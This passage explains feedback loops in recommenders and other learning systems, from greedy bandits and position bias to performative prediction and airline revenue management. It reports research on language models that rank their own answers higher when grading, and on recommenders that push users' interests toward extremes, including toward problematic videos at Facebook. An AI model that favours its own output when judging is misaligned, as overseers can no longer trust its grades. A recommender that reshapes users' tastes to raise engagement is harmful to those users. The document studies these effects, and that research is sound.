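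An inferior option is self-identifiable if its own true value is enough to show that it is not the best. Formally, option a must be inferior under every function f on the list for which f(a) = f*(a). The whole problem is self-identifiable if this holds for every inferior option. A decoy is a function f_dec on the list whose best option, a_dec, has the same value under f_dec and f* but is not the best under f*:

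f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*),

where a* is the truly best option. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy.

Suppose the shop knows that one of these two functions is correct.

| Function | A's value | B's value | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 60% | 50% | A |
| f₂ | 40% | 50% | B |

If f₁ is correct, f₂ is a decoy, because B sells at 50% under both and showing B more often cannot distinguish them. If A fails its single trial, which happens 40% of the time, f₂ fits better and the shop shows B from then on. If f₂ is correct, f₁ is not a decoy, because a shop that wrongly believes f₁ will show A, and A's poor sales will correct the belief. Here too, the error lasts only when the shop underrates A.

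Now suppose f₂ has A selling at 50% and B at 60%, and f₁ is still correct. The two values add up to 110% under both functions, so showing B also gives evidence about A. If the shop shows B and finds that it sells at 50%, only f₁ fits. The shop then knows that A is better without having shown it, so this problem is self-identifiable.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that the presence of a decoy determines whether the greedy rule can fail:

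- If the problem is self-identifiable, regret grows no faster than a constant times log T, whatever the initial data.
- If there is a decoy and the recommender starts with one trial of each option, there is a positive chance that it offers the decoy's best option in every later round. Its regret is then linear.

The proof of the positive half starts with the gap Γ, the smallest nonzero difference between f* and any other function on the list, over all options. Once the recommender has offered an inferior option often enough, that option's average is very likely to be within Γ/2 of its true value. The functions that still fit the data well then all have the correct value for that option. Self-identifiability implies that the option is inferior under all of them, so the recommender stops offering it. With K options, this takes about K/Γ² offers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

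The negative half combines two independent events. The first is that every option except a_dec happens to perform about as the decoy predicts in the initial trials. The second is that the average for a_dec then stays near its true value forever. If both happen, the decoy always fits best and the recommender never stops choosing a_dec. Each event has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both happen.

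Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound on the probability of failure can be extremely small. The bound is e^(−cK/Γ²) for some constant c, where Γ is now the gap between the decoy and the other functions. In the example with f₁ and f₂, K is 2 and Γ is 0.2, so with c = 1 the bound is e^(−50), or about 2 in 10²². The actual probability is 40%, or 46% if the results are normally distributed, as the theorem assumes. The theorem therefore identifies the problems in which the greedy rule can fail, but is little help in estimating how often it will.

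Decoys exist in almost all problems of several standard types. In one type, the options lie on a scale, such as prices, and their value follows a curve with a single peak. Suppose the true curve is 0.6 − (a − 0.5)², which peaks at a = 0.5. At a = 0.4 its value is 0.59. The curve 0.59 − (a − 0.4)² peaks there with the same value, so it is a decoy. A recommender that has settled on 0.4 keeps choosing it, and the values it records match its predictions.

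### Varied users and the right model

The greedy rule is much more likely to succeed when users differ and the recommender can see how. Suppose it predicts each response by adding up features of the user and the option, such as how well a film matches the user's taste for comedy, each multiplied by an unknown weight. If the same d weights apply to all options, d sufficiently different observations determine all of them, apart from noise. Slivkins and colleagues show that if every option's features vary enough from user to user, even a bad way of assigning options to users produces these observations. No decoy can then exist, because the variety among users provides the information that the recommender would otherwise have to get by deliberate exploration.

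In principle, even slight random variation in the features of every option is enough to keep regret far below linear. Earlier work that Slivkins and colleagues cite bounds the regret at roughly √T/σ, where σ is the size of the variation, so halving the variation doubles the bound.

These results depend on a model of the right form as well as varied users. If the recommender assumes only that similar users respond similarly to similar options, decoys exist in almost every problem. Decoys can also remain in the additive model if one option has a feature that no other option shares. Suppose a music app adds its first podcast and wrongly gives the feature "podcast" a large negative weight. It will not recommend the podcast, and its data on songs cannot correct the weight, however varied the listeners are. The guarantees also assume that the true reward function is on the recommender's list, which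 a real platform cannot take for granted.

Without a shared model, differences between users can even hide a mistake. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) finds that with only one kind of user, requiring a greedy rule to earn a minimum revenue from every option keeps regret below linear, because the system has to keep offering every option. But suppose there are two groups of users. Product 1 earns 1 unit from the first group and 2 from the second, and product 2 earns the reverse. If early results lead the system to offer product 1 to the first group and product 2 to the second, each product earns 1 unit. That is well above a required minimum of 0.1, so the system keeps making the same offers and never learns that swapping the products would double its revenue.

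The greedy rule also does well when there are very many options, many of them nearly as good as the best. Slivkins and colleagues cite results for cases with far more than √T options whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The recommender may drop the best option after an unlucky trial, but it is likely to settle on another that is almost as good. Users then lose very little, although the seller of the dropped option can lose all of its exposure.

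## When being recommended raises the recorded result

If recommending a product raises its recorded sales, a shop can keep recommending a worse product even when it has measured the better one perfectly.

The following two-product model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Every visitor sees products A and B side by side and can buy either, both or neither. Without a recommendation, 50% of visitors buy A and 55% buy B, so the true gap is 5 percentage points in B's favour. The shop puts a "recommended for you" badge on one product, which raises that product's sales rate by b. After each round, the shop gives the badge to whichever product sold better. Each round has enough visitors for us to ignore chance.

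| Badge effect b | Sales with the badge on A | Sales with the badge on B | Where the badge ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A 60%, B 55% | A 50%, B 65% | Wherever it started |
| 0.03 | A 53%, B 55% | A 50%, B 58% | On B |

With b = 0.10, whichever of A and B has the badge first keeps it. With b = 0.03, A loses the badge as soon as the shop has measured B correctly. If bad luck put B's sales at 52% in one round, A would keep the badge for that round but lose it soon after.

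Under the greedy rule, a worse product can keep the badge only if b exceeds the true gap between the two products, which limits how much worse it can be. If the products are equally good, any positive b makes the first choice permanent.

### Evidence from outside the loop

Suppose the shop also knows how A and B sell on a partner site that has no badges. It gives these figures weight w and its own figures weight 1 − w. With the badge on A, A now scores 0.50 + (1 − w)b and B still scores 0.55, so A holds its place only if

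(1 − w)b > the true gap.

With b = 0.10 and w = 0.6, 4 points of inflation remain, so A scores 54% and B gets the badge. With w = 0.4, A scores 56% and keeps it. For B to get the badge, the weight on the outside figures has to exceed 1 − gap/b, which is 50% here. If the gap is one point, the weight has to exceed 90%. If the products are equal, the first choice becomes permanent unless the outside figures get full weight.

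In the patrol model, which had no inflation, any positive weight was enough to even out two equal areas. Here the shop gives the whole badge to the leader, so even a little remaining inflation keeps the badge with the leader.

### Recommenders that only lean towards the leader

Many recommenders choose partly at random, with better odds for the option that has the higher estimate. Let x be the share of visitors who see the badge on A. A then sells at its true rate plus bx, and B at its true rate plus b(1 − x). Suppose the shop sets the next round's share with a logistic function of the difference between the two sales rates:

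x = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (A's rate − B's rate))).

The slope β determines how strongly the shop favours the leader. At β = 30, a product with a 2-point lead gets 65% of the badges, and one with a 10-point lead gets 95%. As β grows, the formula approaches the greedy rule.

If the products are equally good, the difference in recorded rates is b(2x − 1). An even split produces no difference, so it can continue. To see whether it survives a small disturbance, let A's share be ½ + ε. A's recorded lead is then 2bε. Near its midpoint the logistic function has a slope of β/4, so A's share in the next round is about

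½ + (β/4) × 2bε = ½ + (βb/2)ε.

If βb is below 2, the excess shrinks each round and the split returns to even. If βb is above 2, the excess grows and the even split is unstable.

With β = 30 and b = 0.10, βb is 3. A's share rises from 55% to 57%, 61% and 66% in the next three rounds, passes 90% in the eighth round and settles at about 93%.

| βb | Long-run split between two equal products |
|---|---|
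| 2 or less | 50% and 50% |
| 2.2 | 75% and 25% |
| 3 | 93% and 7% |
| 4 | 98% and 2% |
| 6 | 99.7% and 0.3% |

The leading option dominates but has no monopoly, because the logistic function never reaches 100%. When βb is 3, B still gets the badge 7% of the time, but this is not enough to restore the even split. Outside evidence works better here than under the greedy rule. Giving it weight w replaces b with (1 − w)b, so when βb is 3, a weight of one third is enough to restore the even split.

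It is also harder for a worse product to stay ahead. With b = 0.10 and a gap of 5 points, A keeps the badge under the greedy rule, but at β = 30 its share falls to about 1% whatever its starting share. It can keep most of the badges only if β is above about 72. At β = 30, A can stay ahead only if the other product is less than 1.4 points better. For a worse option to stay ahead, the inflation must therefore always be larger than the gap, and the recommender must also favor the leader strongly enough.

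### Prominent placement

The best-documented cause of inflated clicks is an item's position on the page. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) reports on ten million article recommendations in Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a reference manager. The system shuffled some of the lists at random. In JabRef, users clicked the top recommendation 1.276% of the time, 87% more often than the 0.683% expected if position made no difference. In Sowiport, they clicked it 53% more often than expected. If position multiplies clicks in this way, an article at the top of a JabRef list could get more clicks than one in an average position, even if users would click the second article up to 87% more often when both were shown in the same position.

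Shuffling matters because a recommender normally puts its best items first. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) finds that, on a platform for short-term jobs, the chance that a worker marks a job as a favourite falls by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. Nobody randomised the order, so the fall reflects both the effect of position and real differences between the jobs.

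In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) describe the usual model of this effect for the online shop Zalando. A user clicks an item only if they look at it and find it relevant, and the chance that they look at position k is proportional to 1/k^c, where c measures the strength of the bias. If c = 1, users are half as likely to look at the second position as the first. Suppose the top item is relevant to 6% of users and the one below it to 10%. For the same number of displays, the top item then gets six clicks for every five on the other, so a recommender that ranks by clicks keeps the less relevant item on top.

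The inflation also depends on which result the system records. *The Power of Rankings* uses a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia ordered some hotel lists at random. A hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had clicked. A system that ranks by purchases per click would therefore avoid the inflation that affects clicks and purchases per display.

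### Credit for what users would have done anyway

Someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat. Without the recommendation, they might have searched for a hat and reached the same page. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to measure how often shoppers would have reached the page anyway. They used nine months of browsing logs from 2.1 million users, in which about 30% of visits to product pages came from recommendations.

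Sharma and colleagues looked for products whose direct traffic suddenly jumped, for example after an author appeared on television, while direct traffic to a product recommended on the same page stayed level. The level traffic suggests that interest in the second product had not changed, so the recommendation must have caused any extra clicks on it. Dividing those clicks by the number of extra visitors to the first product gives the recommendation's causal click rate. From more than 4,000 such products, they estimate that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. The estimate covers only one kind of recommendation ("Customers who bought this also bought") and products with sudden jumps in traffic, so it may not apply to others.

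Counting every click as a success can lead a recommender to choose the wrong option. Suppose that out of every 100 people who look at the gloves, four click on a recommended hat, but three of them would have found it by searching. If the shop recommended a scarf instead, two would click on it, and neither would have found it otherwise. A recommender that counts clicks would choose the hat, although the scarf brings in twice as many additional visits. As long as the shop recommends the hat, its log counts the three people who would have found it anyway as successes of the recommendation.

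### Language models that grade their own answers

Developers increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to grade the output of such models. A model that grades its own answers may score them too high. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that those answers may also score higher because they are better, so a fair test needs an independent measure of quality.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their clinical work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For every answer, the researchers compared its rank from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. This keeps the quality of the answer fixed and changes only the judge. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places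 higher than the others did, and all eight models showed the effect. Four of them show how much it varied:

| Model | Average rank of its answers (all judges) | Places gained when it judged itself | Comparisons its answers won when it judged itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

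The last column is misleading on its own. Claude Opus 5 won nearly every comparison largely because the other judges also ranked its answers best, while Qwen 3.8 27B lost most of its comparisons despite slightly favouring its own answers. Removing the grading criteria left the average effect almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Revealing the models' names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Ansari and colleagues therefore suspect that models respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than to the name. The effect was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Doctors have not yet finished rating the answers, so it is unclear whether a model's own ranking or the other models' rankings better reflect clinical quality.

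An earlier study, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), found much less self-preference. It looked at questions on which a model's own answer was wrong or inferior. A model may vote for such an answer only because the question is too hard for it to judge, so the researchers replaced the answer with an equally poor one from another model and asked the same judge again. Over 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap, so only about 10% was specific to the judge's own answers. But the results varied between models. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54% of the vote, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, while for Llama 3.1 70B the difference was slightly negative.

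The two findings are hard to compare because Roytburg and colleagues tested older models on different tasks, and Ansari and colleagues did not run the same control. But uncertainty is unlikely to explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad would rank its own near the middle on average. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them near the middle, at about 4.7.

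Self-preference becomes part of a feedback loop only if the choice of model affects which model does the grading. If a clinic always uses the same judge, that judge's own answers have a fixed advantage, which is an ordinary bias. If the clinic instead lets its current model grade the candidates for the next round, each model gains the advantage when the clinic adopts it and loses it when the clinic drops it. The advantage then works like the badge. Hiring could produce similar distortions, since *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) finds that language models prefer résumés they wrote to equivalent ones written by people. People's ratings also tend to move towards a predicted rating shown on the screen.

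### When recommendations change what people want

The badge changed sales but not tastes, so A sells at 50% again if the shop removes the badge. But someone who hears a lot of jazz because an app recommends it may come to like jazz. The app's record of their enthusiasm is then correct, and the true value has changed.

In the two-product model, suppose that recommending a product also raises its true sales rate by d for as long as the shop keeps recommending it. Under the greedy rule, A now holds its place if

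(1 − w)b + d > the original gap.

If the outside figures come from people whose tastes have changed in the same way, using them removes the badge's direct effect, b, but not the change in taste, d. With d = 0.06, A sells to 56% of visitors without b, and B sells to 55%. A has really become the better seller, but B would have reached 61% if the shop had recommended it instead. More accurate measurement cannot reveal this, because which product sells better now depends on which one the shop promoted.

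Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give conditions under which such a change goes on without limit. They describe a user's interest in an item by a number, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. To separate the user's behaviour from the recommender's, they first consider a single item that the system shows over and over again. Their two theorems, leaving out a technical continuity condition, are:

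- **Weak degeneracy.** Suppose there is some level of interest at or above which each showing has a chance of raising interest further, and at or below which each showing has a chance of lowering it further. Then, with probability one, interest will at some point move further from zero than any limit one cares to name, though it may come back.
- **Strong degeneracy.** Suppose also that no single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount. When interest is high enough, the average change is upward by at least some fixed amount, and when it is low enough, the average change is downward by at least that amount. Then interest goes to plus or minus infinity for good.

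The proof of the first theorem relies on long runs of steps in one direction, since a long enough run takes interest out of any given range. Such a run may be unlikely, but its probability never falls below some positive minimum, so it eventually happens. For the second theorem, once interest is far enough out, the average drift outweighs the random variation, and there is a better than even chance that interest never returns. If it does return, it will leave again with the same chance of staying out, so it eventually leaves for good.

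The first theorem assumes so little that it covers even a user who tires of an item, so that each click lowers interest and each showing without a click raises it. Interest then keeps returning to the middle, but over an infinite time it still makes arbitrarily large excursions. If the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−interest)) and each showing changes interest by 0.01, interest would typically take more than 10²⁰ showings to move from 0 to 1. Weak degeneracy therefore does not imply that anyone would notice a change, and only the second theorem describes runaway feedback.

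### A perfectly accurate recommender

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user and a recommender with 100 items, five of which it showed at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicked with the probability given above. Each click changed the user's interest in the item by δ, and each showing without a click changed it by −δ. Each item had its own δ, a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. If δ is 0.01 and the user starts out clicking on an item 73% of the time, about 280 showings raise this to 95%, ignoring chance variation.

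They compared five recommenders by how fast the user's interests moved away from their starting values:

| Speed of change | Recommender | Items it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Those with the highest δ |
| Second | Oracle | Those with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
| Third | Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates in a random draw from its current estimates |
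| Fourth | UCB | Those with the highest average click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty |
| Slowest | Random | Any five |

Both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items under every recommender except the random one. The Oracle, which had access to the user's exact interests, changed them faster than the two methods that had to learn from clicks. It always showed items that the user was likely to click, and each click on an item with a positive δ made another click on it more likely. Random recommendations also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

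Jiang and colleagues write that their second theorem implies that interest in every simulated item goes to infinity, but the theorem applies only to items with a positive δ, which are about half of them. For the others, clicks lower interest, which pulls it back towards the middle. This does not affect the comparison much, because the recommenders that aim for clicks concentrate on items in which interest grows.

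Greater accuracy does not always speed up the process either. When the researchers added a little random noise to the Oracle's knowledge, interests changed faster. Without noise, the Oracle stuck to items that the user had liked from the start, but noise helped it find others whose appeal grew more quickly. Adding more noise slowed the change again. Interests changed fastest with the Optimal Oracle, which knew how showing each item would affect them. It also gets the most clicks in the long run, so a company that judged recommenders by clicks would prefer the one that changes users' interests most.

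A larger choice of items slowed the change in interest under the random recommender and the two learning methods, but sped it up under both Oracles, which had more items with fast-growing interest to choose from. Constantly adding new items can stop the change. If the catalogue does not grow at least in proportion to time, the recommender has to show some item infinitely often, and interest in that item may run away. In simulations of 10,000 steps, growth in proportion to the square root of time was enough to stop the change under the random recommender and nearly enough under UCB. Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time, and no growth rate tested stopped the change under either Oracle.

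The model has one user and treats items as independent, so liking one jazz record does not affect interest in another. Jiang and colleagues also note that nobody can observe interest directly, which makes the theory difficult to test on real users.

### Preference amplification at Facebook

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) addresses the second of these simplifications. Its model uses matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get a score, which it converts into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. A reaction to one item therefore changes the predictions for similar ones. The system recommends each item with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), which for two items is the same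 logistic rule as in the shop with the badge.

The central assumption is that users respond a little more strongly than the system predicts. If an item's score is positive, the real chance that the user likes it is above the prediction, and if the score is negative, it is below. For example, under the paper's formula with a medium sensitivity of 0.5, when the system predicts a 62% chance that a user likes an item, the real chance is 79%. Once the system has learned to predict 79%, the real chance has risen to 85%. This effect shrinks as opinions become firm, but the prediction never catches up with the real chance.

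Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, when the items differ enough from one another, the system would stay unchanged only if it attributed no preferences to the user. From any other starting point, the user's list of numbers, treated as a vector, increases in magnitude at every step. If the items' features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score also moves further from zero. The proof does not establish how fast this happens. The result follows fairly directly from the assumption that users always respond more strongly than the system predicts, so it is best not read as evidence that they do.

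In simulations with artificial items and with ratings of films and songs, the predicted chance that a user would like an item moved towards either 0 or 1. With a larger β, recommendations narrowed more quickly to items similar to those the user had liked at first. In another simulation, some items were problematic but appealed to the user. The chance of recommending them kept rising, whether they made up 1% or 0.1% of the catalogue. The recommender reached them through ordinary items that resembled the user's initial tastes.

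Facebook also tested a remedy on its video recommender. The researchers picked users who had seen borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, in more than 25% of their videos over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the usual recommendations. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The rise suggests that the system had been showing these users more of the videos than was best even for engagement. But the experiment did not measure whether recommendations had changed anyone's tastes. The result could have been the same if users' tastes had not changed and the system had overestimated how much they wanted the videos.

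## How runaway feedback differs from ordinary model error

A feedback loop and a plain overestimate can look the same in a log, and the Facebook test could not distinguish them. An ordinary model error is a wrong estimate from data that do not depend on the model's own choices. The model may have too few records, or it may have the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. In runaway feedback, the model's choices help produce the records it learns from, and the usual remedies work differently.

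| | Ordinary model error | Runaway feedback with inflated results |
|---|---|---|
| More data | Removes errors due to chance, though not those due to the wrong form of model | Makes the system more certain of an inflated figure |
| Starting point | Matters less and less | Can determine the final result |
| Better-fitting model | Reduces the error | Fits the inflated records more closely |
| Held-out test set | Usually exposes the error | Agrees with the model |
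| Retraining | Usually helps | Preserves the mistake or makes it worse |

### A prediction that comes true

Suppose a shop recommends product A to almost every visitor, while a few visitors find product B through the search box. As in the badge example, a recommendation adds ten percentage points to a product's sales rate, which would otherwise be 50% for A and 55% for B. The shop predicts sales rates of 60% for A and 55% for B, and it records the same rates. Every prediction it can check is correct, so it keeps recommending A. If it recommended B instead, it would record 65% and sell five more units per hundred recommendations.

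More data will not reveal this problem. The standard error of A's sales rate is about 0.35 percentage points after 20,000 recommendations and 0.035 after two million, but the rate stays close to 60%. That figure is a correct forecast of how often A sells when recommended. It misleads the shop only when compared with B's 55%, which comes from visitors who got no recommendation.

Developers usually check a model on a held-out test set, which is data kept out of training. Suppose the shop's test set contains 20,000 recommendations of A and 12,000 sales. A model that predicts 0.60 has an average squared error of 0.24, and one that predicts A's true value of 0.50 has an error of 0.25, so the inflated figure scores better. The test set contains no recommendations of B, so a model that correctly predicts 0.65 for B gets the same score as one that predicts 0.55. Held-out data can show that a model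 has mistaken noise for a pattern, but this test set comes from the same loop as the training data and contains the same inflation.

A better model could in principle estimate the effect of a recommendation and subtract it, but only if the log included some product both with and without a recommendation. Here product A is always recommended and product B never is, so a model cannot use the log to separate the effect of the recommendation from the difference between the products.

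A one-off evaluation can also show a change in the wrong direction. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and Ferragina (2026) simulated recommenders on retail and music data. Users who followed recommendations more often seemed to consume a wider variety of items. But when the researchers held constant how often users followed recommendations and tracked them over time, variety fell under every recommender.

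### The optimizer's curse

A system can overrate its chosen option without any feedback. If it picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because luck then has less influence on the choice. The following figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because a simulation error made most of the overestimates reported in the original paper too small.

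| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Now suppose a shop shows three products 100 times each, without badges, and each product sells to 10% of the people who see it. Chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of 3 points, so the highest of the three averages about 12.5%. If the shop shows that top seller another 900 times without a badge, it sells to 10% of those visitors on average, and its overall rate falls to about 10.3%. If the shop instead gives it a badge that adds two points, it sells to 12% of the next 900 visitors on average, and its overall rate stays at about 12%. To a manager, the later sales would seem to confirm the early rate, even though the early rate was high by luck and the badge inflated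 the later one.

As before, new data correct the rates of only the products the shop still shows, so the lowest of the three rates, about 7.5% on average, may never recover.

Statisticians can reduce the curse before choosing by pulling each estimate towards the average of all of them, most strongly where data are scarce. This is a form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, attributes that approach to Smith and Winkler and to a similar article published a year later. The adjustment would bring the lucky 12.5% much closer to 10%, but it would hardly change a figure of 12% from a million showings with a badge, because such a large sample leaves little uncertainty.

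### Beliefs that nobody tests

In game theory, a self-confirming equilibrium is a situation in which each player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Their beliefs about what would follow from other moves can be wrong. The shop is in a similar position if it believes that B would still sell at 55% with a recommendation, because it never recommends B and so never finds out whether that is true.

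Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, compare two mistakes a government can make. A government that wrongly expects a bad policy to work adopts it and sees it fail, but one that wrongly expects a good policy to fail never adopts it and so gets no evidence against its belief. The greedy shop had the same problem with an underrated product, though the government's false belief can also be about how other people would react.

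In one example, an agency sets investment policy for two countries. Each unit of foreign investment is worth a combined 3 to the country and the investor if the country grants the investor a monopoly, and 4 if it requires competition. Usually both countries grant monopolies, and the investor puts one unit into each. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts both units into the other. In the agency's records, therefore, refusing yields nothing and granting a monopoly yields at least 3. But if both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both, and each country would yield 4.

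The agency's data on refusals are accurate, but they all come from years when only one country refused. Similarly, the shop can learn from search-box sales how B sells without a recommendation, but it needs to know how B would sell with one. Exploration helps only if it includes the situation that the decision would create.

Fudenberg and Levine also distinguish losses that players can see from losses they could discover only by acting differently. They apply this distinction to laboratory experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money and another accepts or rejects the offer. The proposers' undiscovered losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly accepted by rejecting offers. The five sales per hundred that the shop misses are also undiscovered, so they don't appear in its sales reports.

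### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest prediction error when every model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

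They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Let X be a feature with the value 1 or −1, and let θ be the model's one adjustable number. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, but the real probability is

½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Take μ = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and X = 1. If θ starts at zero, retraining changes it to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε), or 0.143. The model then predicts heads 64.3% of the time, and heads comes up 64.3% of the time.

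The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25, at which the model predicts 75% although the real probability is only 67.5%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because its predictions make the outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. This value is optimal only for prediction error, and a recommender could reduce that error by making users more predictable without serving them any better.

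Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Under similar conditions, they prove a limit on how far stable models can be from optimal ones. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this limit can be too loose to be useful, and that a stable model can even be the worst one available.

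In their example, the data consist of one number, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. Each update reduces the loss on the current data, but once the data have adjusted to the new model, the loss is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 at the start towards 0, its highest possible value. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas make sense outside it.

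The coin has only one stable model, so its starting point has no lasting effect. The shop has two stable states, one that recommends A and one that recommends B, and retraining preserves whichever it starts in. The convergence theorem does not cover the greedy rule, because a tiny change in an estimate can switch every recommendation from one product to the other. Retraining can also fail to settle. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) points out that each updated model may change the data again, which calls for another update.

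### How airlines can learn to sell too cheaply

Retraining an airline's demand model can turn a moderate error into a severe one. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies an airline that sells the same seats at a high and a low fare and reserves some for high-fare customers. Some customers buy the high fare only when the low one has sold out, so the airline sells fewer high-fare tickets when it offers more low-fare seats. It interprets this as a fall in high-fare demand, reserves fewer seats on the next flight, and sells fewer high-fare tickets again.

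The airline sets the protection level by Littlewood's rule, a standard method. It reserves a seat for high-fare customers as long as the high fare, multiplied by the chance that someone will pay it, is more than the low fare. If the fares are 1 and 0.7, it reserves the number of seats that it expects high-fare demand to exceed 70% of the time. The rule works if high-fare demand does not depend on the number of cheap seats, but with flexible customers it does.

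A conference paper by the same researchers, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives an example with 100 seats. The airline believes that an average of 75 low-fare customers arrive first, followed by 75 high-fare customers. In fact, the first 50 customers want only the low fare, the next 50 are flexible, and the last 50 want only the high fare. The best protection level is 95, but the airline's model gives 70. Ignoring chance variation, protecting 95 seats brings in 98.5, protecting 70 brings in 91, and protecting none brings in 70.

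If the airline kept its wrong model and never updated it, it would lose less than a tenth of its possible revenue. But if it starts with a protection level of 100 and adjusts it after every flight based on high-fare sales, the loss can grow. In this example, those sales almost never exceed the number of protected seats, so the updates keep lowering the level. In all ten simulated histories, it fell towards the worst possible value. The effect can also occur if the airline counts would-be buyers who arrive after the flight is full.

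In the shop, the winner could depend on early luck, but the airline's system ends in the same bad state whatever its history. The airline's wrong assumption about its customers is an ordinary model error, and the feedback loop makes the damage much larger.

### When the errors disappear

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) analyses how a model's errors change when it repeatedly learns from data that its predictions have influenced. An earlier paper, *Analysis of hidden feedback loops in machine learning systems* (2021), simulates a service that estimates house prices. Some users settle on a price near the estimate, and the service later trains on those prices.

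Let an error be the recorded value minus the prediction, and let f_t be the probability density of the errors at step t. The main theorem assumes that one fixed function g, with a finite total area, and a sequence of non-negative numbers ψ_t satisfy

f_t(x) ≤ ψ_t × |g(ψ_t × x)|

for every x and t. This is the version for a single predicted number. Roughly speaking, ψ_t measures how tightly the errors cluster around zero, and doubling it halves their spread. The theorem covers two limits:

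- If ψ_t grows without bound, the errors shrink to zero. Veprikov and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop.
- If ψ_t falls to zero, the errors spread out without limit. They call this error amplification, or a negative loop.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that in systems theory, positive feedback amplifies the effect of an input and negative feedback weakens it. In this positive feedback loop, the recorded errors vanish because people increasingly make the records match the predictions. If buyers always paid exactly what a house-price service estimated, its recorded error would be zero even if it had valued the houses badly.

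Veprikov and colleagues tested the theorem with linear regression models on two artificial data sets of 2,000 items each. At each step they took an item and, with probability p, replaced its real value with a random one centred on the model's prediction. A parameter s set how widely these random values varied. (They call s "adherence", although a higher value means that users follow the predictions less closely.) Three settings produced three different results:

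| Share of predictions used, p | Spread around the prediction, s | What happened to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Shrank towards zero |
| 100% | 3 | Kept growing |
| 10% | 0.9 | Stayed about the same |

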